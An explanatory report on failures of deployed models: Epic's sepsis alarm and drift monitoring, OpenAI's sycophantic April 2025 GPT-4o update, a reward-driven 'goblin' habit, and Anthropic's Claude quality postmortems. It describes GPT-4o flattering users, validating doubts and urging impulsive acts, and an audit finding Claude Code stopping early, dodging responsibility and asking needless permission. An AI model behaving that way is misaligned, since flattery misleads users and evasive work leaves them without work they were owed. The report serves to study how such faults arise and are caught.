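Leakage explains only part of the drop. Prediction is also harder for any model early in a stay, when there is less data. To check this, the researchers built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That is a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so perhaps a bit over a third of the drop in Epic's model came from its reliance on clinicians.

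There is also some evidence that the alarm helped. In *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Siwicki covers a study from the MetroHealth hospital system in Cleveland in which the alerts led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. An alert might speed up treatment even when a doctor already suspects sepsis. But Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no gain in speed, so the benefit may depend on how staff respond to the alert.

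### What changed in version 2

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before, and it replaced billing codes with Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. Hospitals can also retrain the model on their own patients. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations were using version 2 and more than 100 were still using the original.

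Version 2 predicts sepsis better than version 1. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. When they counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. In a 2025 study of an emergency department, Currey and Tarabichi found an AUC of 0.90 for the new version and 0.77 for the old one.

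False alarms are still common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Catching that share required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results. The figures also leave out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using the scores at that point. At Michigan this excluded 30% of sepsis cases.

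Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, without showing its scores to staff. The AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85 depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. They also repeated the leakage test and concluded that performance did not drop significantly before treatment. That holds for blood cultures and antibiotics under Sepsis-3. But when they kept only predictions from before the first lactate order, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, which is hard to call insignificant. (Another measure, which puts more weight on how often alarms are right, improved.)

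Most of these figures come from evaluating the model once per stay, by its highest score, but staff get alerts throughout a stay. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated version 2 both ways on 31,951 stays in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. The AUC was 0.86 per stay. For hourly predictions of whether sepsis would follow within eight hours, it was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. Silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, a common remedy for alert fatigue, lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later correct ones.

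Tufts had not retrained the model on its own patients, which probably made it less accurate. The four health systems in the larger validation had retrained it on theirs, and their AUCs for individual predictions over the following 12 hours were 0.75 to 0.85. Even at those four, staff would have had to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis.

### What a drift monitor computes

In 2020, nurses' complaints led Michigan to pause the alarm. Software could in principle have raised the issue first. A drift monitor compares recent data with data from a reference period and sends an alert when they differ too much. One common measure is the population stability index. It sorts patients into groups, for instance by score, and computes

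PSI = Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ) × ln(*a*ᵢ / *e*ᵢ)

where *e*ᵢ is the share of patients in group *i* during the reference period and *a*ᵢ is the share now. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little has changed and a value above 0.25 means a serious shift.

The 24-hospital figures give a rough idea of how this would have worked. If patients are split only into those with an alert and those without, the rise from 9% to 21% gives a PSI of about 0.10. That barely counts as a change, even though Michigan's nurses were already getting too many alerts by about that week. A monitor with more groups might have reacted sooner, but a doubled alert rate is already a large change.

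A significance test is more sensitive, but it can raise false alarms. Seven weeks before the first COVID-19 case, 8.5% of patients had an alert on an average day. Three weeks later it was 9.6%. With about 10,000 patients in each group, a standard test would find a difference this large about 1% of the time if nothing had changed. These were the lowest and highest rates in the eight weeks before the pandemic, so the difference is less surprising than the 1% suggests. Still, a monitor that compared those two weeks would have raised an alarm over no particular change. Testing many inputs produces more false alarms. Version 2 uses 66 inputs, so a hospital that tested each one daily at the usual 5% level would get about three false alarms a day even without drift.

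Many real shifts are harmless. The input that changed may have little weight in the model, or the hospital may admit more elderly patients, whom the model already scores correctly, so staff need the extra alerts. A harmful shift can also leave the inputs looking normal. A schema, which lists the values each input may take, would accept a temperature of 39°C both before and during a pandemic. A monitor that compares only inputs can't detect a change in *P*(*y* | *x*), because it has no data on *y*.

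Monitoring the alarm's accuracy directly requires knowing which patients developed sepsis, and as Singh put it, that is certain only after the fact. A hospital can't count an alert as false until the patient has gone home without developing sepsis, and the median stay for patients without sepsis in the Kamran study was about three and a half days. Some definitions of sepsis also require several days of antibiotics, and billing codes usually come after discharge.

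Even if outcomes were known instantly, Michigan Medicine would have too few sepsis cases to measure the AUC precisely each week. It had about eight cases a day in the 2021 validation, or 56 a week. For that many cases, a standard formula for the uncertainty of an AUC gives a margin of about 0.08 either way, so a true AUC of 0.63 could easily come out at 0.56 one week and 0.70 the next. Dutta and colleagues did compute a weekly AUC and found no drift, but they had over four times as many cases per week, and their study ended in August 2024, so it can't rule out later drift.

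The outcomes are also imperfect. Sepsis-3 counts a patient only if someone ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so it misses untreated cases. An alert could also prompt those orders and so appear correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis rates stayed at their historical levels, which is reassuring but indirect evidence. The recorded onset can also be too late to be useful. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians reviewed written versions of real cases and on average would have started antibiotics seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset.

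Another approach checks each patient instead of the whole population. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) presents a sepsis model that marks unfamiliar patients as indeterminate and gives them no prediction. This could reduce false alarms on unfamiliar data, but it seems less likely to help when familiar-looking readings have a new cause.

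Clinicians had information that none of these monitors used. They knew that a new disease had arrived, that surgery had stopped, and often why a particular patient had a fever. They could examine someone the model had flagged and judge within a shift whether the alert made sense. Finlayson and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals give staff an easy way to report odd predictions and tell them what happened to each report, while a hospital committee also runs automated monitoring.

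Staff notice false alarms much more readily than missed cases, because a false alarm interrupts someone, while a missed patient looks like any other patient without an alert. In 2018 and 2019 the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan Medicine, and the hospital kept using it. In 2020 nurses complained about too many alerts. Only a count over ten months of records showed how many cases had never triggered an alert.

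## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them far too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Unlike the nurses at Michigan Medicine, who complained about an alarm already in use, some of OpenAI's own testers had doubts before the release, but the company went ahead with it.

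OpenAI explained the episode twice. Its short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. A longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and said the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In a blog post with the same title, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared this second account to a good outage postmortem.

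### How reward signals add up

OpenAI begins with a model trained on a large body of text and fine-tunes it on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each signal covers one quality, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe or whether users like it. OpenAI doesn't publish its formula, but the simplest way to combine signals is a weighted sum:

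*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

Here each *r* is one signal's score and each *w* is the weight the developers give it.

Every signal is a proxy, something a computer can score that stands in for what the developers want. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the ratings are useful. But people sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them, and they usually rate advice before seeing how it turns out.

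The update also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose a user shares a weak business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the candid answer 8 and the flattering one 5. Two new signals, one based on ratings and one that rewards answers for fitting the model's memory of the user, each score the candid answer 5 and the flattering one 7. All three signals have a weight of 1.

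| Signals in use | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 8 | 5 | Candid, by 3 |
| Primary and ratings | 13 | 12 | Candid, by 1 |
| Primary and memory | 13 | 12 | Candid, by 1 |
| All three | 18 | 19 | Flattering, by 1 |

Suppose each new signal also improves the answers to other prompts. An engineer who tests either one alone then sees a gain, and the candid answer still comes out ahead. With both, the flattering answer wins, although the primary signal favours candour by as much as before. A test that recorded the margin would have given some warning, because each change cuts it from 3 to 1. (Real training shifts probabilities gradually, so the switch would be less abrupt.)

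OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, an article from MIT's LIDS laboratory, describes a later user study of this effect in long-running conversations. The researchers had found no earlier work on sycophancy over such long periods.

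### Four checks before release

OpenAI puts a candidate model through four kinds of checks. The table combines the company's account with *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

| Check | What it covers | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
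| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Experienced staff spend a long time talking to the model | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of many candidates |
| A/B tests | Small groups of users get different versions, and the company compares their ratings and usage | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |

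None of the evaluations a model had to pass before release tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had a written rule against it. The 11 April version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document that sets out how its models should behave, has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". It says the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku with the wrong number of syllables, and an answer that praises the poem without mentioning the error counts as a violation. It was possible to test for such behaviour, since Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

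The A/B tests were a poor check on this update because OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as part of both training and testing. If flattery raises ratings, it raises them in both, so a good test result could not show whether the new reward signal was sound. Like a canary release, the test exposed only a few users to the fault, but OpenAI mistook signs of the fault for success.

The two sources give different accounts of what the expert testers said. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The team thought the model prolonged conversations too readily and praised users extravagantly. Both accounts could be true if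 the discussion never became a formal test result.

The lesson about expert judgement depends on how specific the testers' objection was. If they had only a vague feeling, OpenAI had to decide how far to trust an objection that nobody could explain. If they had named the problem, OpenAI had a specific warning and could have checked it in an afternoon with a few dozen prompts like the haiku.

### From release to rollback

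The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users soon complained that ChatGPT flattered them absurdly. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

OpenAI watched feedback and usage over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear to the company that something was wrong. Late that night engineers edited the system prompt, a quick change that reduced much of the harm. They started a full rollback on Monday. It took about 24 hours, because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

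The rollback returned users to a model that was also too sycophantic. OpenAI withdrew the April version, called HH inside the company, and made GG, released in late March, the default again. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included GG. An earlier version might have been less flattering, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

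The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The count can't show how many of the crises the chatbot caused. HH was in general use for only a few days, so any harm from flattery over the longer period would mostly have come from other versions, including the one OpenAI chose as the safe fallback.

### Whether unease should stop a release

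OpenAI launched the update because the results from users were good, and later called the decision "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was to trust evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

There is a good argument for letting testers block a release. They can notice faults that nobody thought to test for, and their impressions don't come from the same ratings that trained the model. OpenAI had expected a fairly subtle update, so delaying it by a week or two would have done little harm, whereas a faulty release could affect the some 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

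People know about the testers' warning because it turned out to be right. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers felt uneasy about an update that caused no trouble. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 10 of every 100 updates have a serious behavioural fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 8 of those and 18 of the 90 sound ones. Their unease would be justified in 8 of 26 cases, or 31%. Blocking all 26 releases might still be worthwhile, but the company would hold back more than two good updates for each bad one. Even a complete record might be too short to show the real rate, since OpenAI made only five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. At that pace, testers also get little of the regular feedback that tends to improve intuition.

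A vague objection is also hard to act on, because engineers don't know what to fix or when they have fixed it. The objection may partly reflect personal taste. When OpenAI later released a less flattering model, some users complained that it was cold and said they felt they had lost a friend.

Experts can also misjudge the effects of flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money, some after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot favoured whatever each person was already inclined to do, but it still brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82.3% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

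That is weaker evidence against OpenAI's testers than it looks. The researchers were predicting how a chatbot would change other people's decisions, and most had correctly expected it to be sycophantic. OpenAI's testers were judging the behaviour of a model they were using themselves, which is easier, though they had less basis for judging how much harm that behaviour would do.

The case supports a short delay better than an open-ended veto. During the delay, testers could collect the answers that bothered them, and engineers could check how often the model gave similar ones. That would have been enough to expose the April fault. If the testers' unease had been unfounded, the company would have lost a few days.

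### What OpenAI changed, and what others measured

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative or A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to spot checks, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates and their known limitations.

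OpenAI then trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic by scoring its answers for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052, and its slower reasoning model scored 0.040, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In early A/B tests of the fast model, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

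These are large improvements, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the method that scored the tests was independent of the one that produced the reward. If both methods missed the same errors, the model could have learned to score well without improving as much as its scores did.

In October 2025 OpenAI updated the model again, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports a 65–80% reduction in answers that fell short of the company's standards in sensitive conversations, and introduces new evaluations, including one for emotional reliance. But the company was still under commercial pressure. That month the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

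Outside researchers have found that flattery remains common. In a study in the journal *Science*, covered by Fortune (2026), all 11 AI systems tested were sycophantic. People trusted and preferred the chatbots that justified their convictions, which gives companies a reason to leave the fault in place. According to The Decoder, the models endorsed a person's actions 38 to 55 percentage points more often than humans, who did so 39% of the time.

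Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 more models from 17 companies, including the leading models of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance showed no significant trend after 2024. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's figures, because a model can stop praising users effusively and still choose arguments that support their views.

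They also found that users wanted flattery less than the *Science* study might suggest. Participants rated a deliberately more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again. Users may like roughly the amount of flattery they already get, in which case their ratings would help keep it at that level without pushing it higher.

One form of sycophancy seems to be fading. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 well-known experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Newer models had largely stopped abandoning correct answers when challenged, but their tendency to give praise that follows the user's preference had grown stronger.

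In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open models at different stages of training and still found models giving way when challenged. The behaviour was largely absent before fine-tuning but present in every model afterwards. This is compatible with Queen and Zou's result if newer models do this much less, since they counted an effect as expired once it fell to a fifth of its original size. The finding fits OpenAI's view that the later stages of training shape this behaviour, though it doesn't show that user ratings in particular are the cause.

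### Goblins

A year after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI traced another unwanted habit to a reward signal. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

The investigation began in November 2025, when users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins a few times asked colleagues to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch. Someone still had to decide whether the increase mattered, and at the time it did not seem especially alarming.

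The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its responses mentioned goblins almost 80 times as often as other responses did. OpenAI then compared training answers that used the creature words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the signal meant to encourage a nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with creatures.

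The company had applied that signal only to the Nerdy personality, yet the habit spread to answers given without that personality. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the model's own answers, including those with goblins, became examples for later fine-tuning. Retiring the personality in March 2026 did not end the problem, then. Engineers also removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before they found the cause. Employees who tried it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed the goblins immediately. The company added an instruction to the prompt to suppress them, the same kind of quick fix it had used on the Sunday night in April 2025.

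## Two postmortems of declining answers from Claude

Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, got worse twice while its weights stayed the same, whereas the flattery and the goblins came from training. In August and September 2025 the faults were in the software that serves the models, and in March and April 2026 they were in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic explained the first decline in *A postmortem of three recent issues* and the second in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Both times Claude kept answering, and users noticed the problem before the company's tests detected it.

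Anthropic had some reason to doubt the first complaints. The Decoder describes two earlier waves of complaints in 2024, both of which the company denied, and some users later said performance had returned to normal. When Anthropic first admitted a fault in August 2025, Willison wrote in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that this was notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded.

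### Three faults at once

Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia's graphics processors, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. Each type of chip needs its own optimisations, so a fault can appear on one and not the others.

The first fault concerned the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Anthropic was preparing some servers to run Sonnet 4, its mid-sized model, with a window of a million tokens. From 5 August, some ordinary short requests went to those servers by mistake and got worse answers, for reasons the postmortem doesn't give. At first this happened to 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change unintentionally sent many more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

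Routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Some of them got a run of bad answers while other people saw nothing unusual, so the public reports contradicted each other.

The second fault began on 25 August, when engineers deployed a wrong setting to TPU servers. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to a token that almost never fits the context. An answer to an English question might have a few Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The third fault, in a compiler, began a day later.

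| Fault | Began | Ended on Anthropic's own service |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | 4 September, with full rollout of the fix by 16 September |
| Corrupted token probabilities | 25 August | 28 August for Opus 4 and 4.1, 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler fault | 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

Anthropic found these bugs one at a time. In its first notice, it attributed the problem to a single rollout that had made Opus 4.1 worse for 56.5 hours. Its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), reported two more bugs on 9 September, and three days later engineers found that one of them had also affected Opus 3.

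### The workaround that hid a bug

At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the most probable token. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers discovered that Claude sometimes dropped that token when running on TPUs, and they deployed a workaround for this case.

The cause was a difference in rounding. Claude computes token probabilities as 16-bit numbers, which hold only two or three significant digits. The TPU's processor natively uses 32-bit numbers, so Google's compiler, XLA, converts some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Two operations that should agree can then use slightly different values for the same probability. In a simplified example, one step calculates the highest probability as 0.4012 and sets that as the minimum for keeping a token. The next step uses the 16-bit value of the same probability, 0.4004, and so discards the most likely token.

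In August 2025 the engineers traced the problem to this mismatch, rewrote the code that selects tokens, and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had also been masking a separate compiler bug. The TPU code used an approximate "top-k" operation to find the most probable tokens quickly. This operation can make small errors among the least likely of those tokens, which hardly matters. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, however, the compiler bug made it return completely wrong results, so Claude could again lose its most probable token.

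This second bug was very hard to reproduce. Its behavior depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Engineers confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5, the small model, and user reports then suggested that Opus 3 was affected too. They never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 but rolled the change back there anyway. They then switched to an exact top-k operation, after finding that it was no longer much slower.

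The engineers correctly diagnosed and repaired the rounding mismatch, but they wrongly assumed that their workaround had no effect beyond the one they wrote it for. Cloudflare's engineers made a similar mistake about the permissions that their column query depended on. Comparing approximate and exact top-k across many batch sizes would probably have exposed the bug before release, but nobody had a reason to suspect the approximate operation.

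### Why the evaluations missed it

Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, made spot checks, and deployed to a small canary group. According to the postmortem, the company "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations", and the evaluations didn't capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

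A calculation shows how much noise matters. Suppose Claude succeeds on 90% of tasks normally and on 60% when a request goes to a wrong server. (These rates are invented, since Anthropic published none.) To compare a period with the fault to a period without it, an evaluation needs roughly this many graded answers from each:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the average success rate of the two periods and *d* is the drop between them. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted and their success rate falls by 30 percentage points, the overall rate falls by only 0.008 × 30 = 0.24 percentage points.

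| Share of requests with the fault | Drop in overall success | Graded answers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.24 points | about 250,000 |
| 16% | 4.8 points | about 740 |
| 100% | 30 points | about 33 |

The last row shows what happens if someone sends the test questions directly to the misconfigured servers. The fault barely changes the service-wide average but is obvious on those servers, so testing each group of servers separately would help far more than a bigger test of the whole service. If the true drop on affected requests was 10 points instead of 30, the first two figures would be eight or nine times higher.

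The same arithmetic explains how users could notice the decline before Anthropic did. Because routing was sticky, an unlucky user's requests kept going to the affected servers, with few good answers to mask the bad ones, and a few dozen requests might be enough to make the decline plain. To Anthropic, that person's complaint looked like any other from an unhappy customer. Even when complaints spiked on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect them to that day's load balancing change.

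The table assumes that test questions take the same path as users' requests. A test run on separate, healthy servers would never find this fault, however large it was. Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, develop more sensitive evaluations, and build better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy.

### Three changes to Claude Code

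Claude Code is a harness around the same models that Anthropic sells through its API, the interface that other companies' programs use. The faults of spring 2026 were in the harness, and Anthropic says they did not affect the API.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. Claude writes out reasoning before it answers, and more reasoning generally gives better results but takes longer. At high effort, some users waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. But the people who complained loudest were doing unusually hard work, and a result for most tasks is weak evidence of how well Claude does on that kind of work. Anthropic announced the change in a dialog and made the setting easier to see in later versions, but most users stayed on the default.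 It restored high effort on 7 April and called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

The second change was a bug in how the harness handled earlier reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps that reasoning in the conversation so that the model has a record of why it made each edit on later turns. Anthropic caches recent conversations, so the next request needs less processing as long as the start of the conversation hasn't changed. After a period of inactivity, the cache drops the conversation and the system has to process all of it again.

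On 26 March engineers shipped an optimisation for sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Since the cache would be empty anyway, the harness was meant to delete old reasoning once, leaving less text to process. Instead, it deleted old reasoning on every later request in the session, keeping only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, the harness deleted even the reasoning from the current task. Claude kept working but repeated itself and made odd choices of tool.

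Each deletion also changed the conversation, so it no longer matched the cache and requests used up people's allowances faster. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic announced on the day the bug shipped that users would reach their session limits sooner during weekday peak hours. Users could easily mistake the bug's effect for this announced change.

The third change was a system prompt instruction to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Engineers added it because Opus 4.7, due on 16 April, tended to write at length. Weeks of internal testing showed no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

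The limit plausibly did harm, because a model uses what it writes between steps as input to its next step. The 3% figure is less certain. If it means a drop of three percentage points from a success rate of 80%, detecting it would take about 2,900 graded answers per version by the formula above, and Anthropic doesn't say how many it had. One evaluation in a broad set is also likely to dip by chance, although chance is a less likely explanation when two models show the same dip.

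InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports a Reddit user's claim that the length instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had withdrawn them. The phrases this user quoted, such as "short and concise", differ from the wording Anthropic removed, so they may belong to other instructions.

### What the reasoning bug got past

The bug that deleted reasoning passed several human and automated code reviews. It also passed unit tests of individual pieces of code, end-to-end tests of the whole product, and automated verification. Anthropic's staff used Claude Code every day without catching it.

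Two unrelated experiments helped hide the bug. One, which ran only inside the company, changed how the servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers who tested the public version often saw correct behaviour. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

Anthropic also blamed the rarity of the trigger, calling idle sessions a "corner case", but for some people they were normal. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 sessions left open at the time of writing, after closing dozens more a few days before, and estimated spending more time in stale sessions than in new ones. A test suite that starts a fresh session for every test can't reach the idle state, and engineers tend to leave out steps like an hour's wait to keep tests fast.

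Afterwards Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on the change that had introduced the bug. With access to all the relevant code repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but it's a single bug that the engineers already knew about. They didn't report how many attempts each model had or how many false warnings Opus 4.7 raises on sound code, which matters a lot if people are to read its warnings. The extra repositories were also part of the result: the review tool did not yet support them, so a better model alone might not have caught the bug in March. Anthropic is now adding that support. (It also uses Claude to respond to incidents, a subject for a later section.)

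### The outside audit

The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. On 2 April, Laurenzo published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo concluded that since February Claude had been reasoning less, stopping too early and editing code before reading enough of it.

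Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts on Hacker News as bcherny, thanked Laurenzo but disputed the main conclusion. In February, Claude Code had begun hiding reasoning from its interface, and the locally stored transcripts no longer contained it. Cherny's reply implies that Claude had helped with the analysis and may have mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning.

That is a serious objection to the audit's estimate that reasoning depth had fallen by about 67% by late February, but it doesn't apply to the counts of what Claude did, which don't depend on visible reasoning. Claw Times, relaying The Register, reports that the average number of times Claude read code before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2. A script that detected Claude stopping early, dodging responsibility or asking for needless permission found no cases before 8 March and about ten a day for the rest of the month.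 The rise began four days after Anthropic lowered the default effort.

The postmortem doesn't account for everything in the audit, because the earliest change it describes dates from March. For February, Cherny pointed to a switch on the 9th that let the model decide how long to reason. Anthropic thought this worked better than a fixed budget and never listed it among the faults. The logs come from one group's demanding work, so they can't show how the average user fared.

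Other public evidence was weaker. On 12 April the operators of a benchmark named BridgeBench announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and presented this as proof that Anthropic had made the model worse. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, replied that the first run had six tasks and the second had 30, VentureBeat reports. On the six tasks they shared, the score had moved from 87.6% to 85.4%. By the formula above, reliably detecting even a true 15-point drop would take about 130 tasks in each run. The date doesn't fit either, because Anthropic had fixed the first two faults by 10 April and didn't introduce the third until the 16th.

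Rising expectations don't fully explain the complaints either. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions the theory that people had got used to something that once felt magical, which may well have increased the number of complaints. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, described two weeks of sloppy, repetitive sessions with the effort set to maximum. The lower default can't explain those sessions, but the deletion of reasoning, still undisclosed at the time, fits them well.

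### The promises of September, the following April

Part of the repair seems to have worked. In August 2025 Anthropic needed weeks to find out that its serving software was at fault. In 2026 it could "immediately confirm" that the API and the serving layer were sound. Anthropic doesn't say how, but continuous evaluations on production systems could make this possible.

Those evaluations couldn't detect the new faults, which were in Claude Code, one layer above the API. A test that sends single questions to the API doesn't leave a Claude Code session idle for an hour or use Claude Code's system prompt. Engineers also still lacked the promised, more sensitive evaluations for prompt changes, since the set they ran before 16 April missed an effect that a broader set later found.

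Anthropic had improved least at handling users' reports. In both postmortems it wrote that early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It published its explanation 43 days after the first fault in 2025 and 50 days after the first fault in 2026. It is hard to say how much faster a good process could have been, because two experiments masked the 2026 bug. Visible failures are much quicker to deal with. In January 2026 a configuration mismatch made Anthropic's load balancer overload some of its servers, and users got errors. The two incidents lasted about two hours in all, according to *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026), while the silent routing fault of 2025 lasted 30 days.

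Both investigations depended on users. In 2025, their reports prompted the investigation and showed that the compiler fault had affected Opus 3. In 2026, Anthropic wrote that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples had "ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems".

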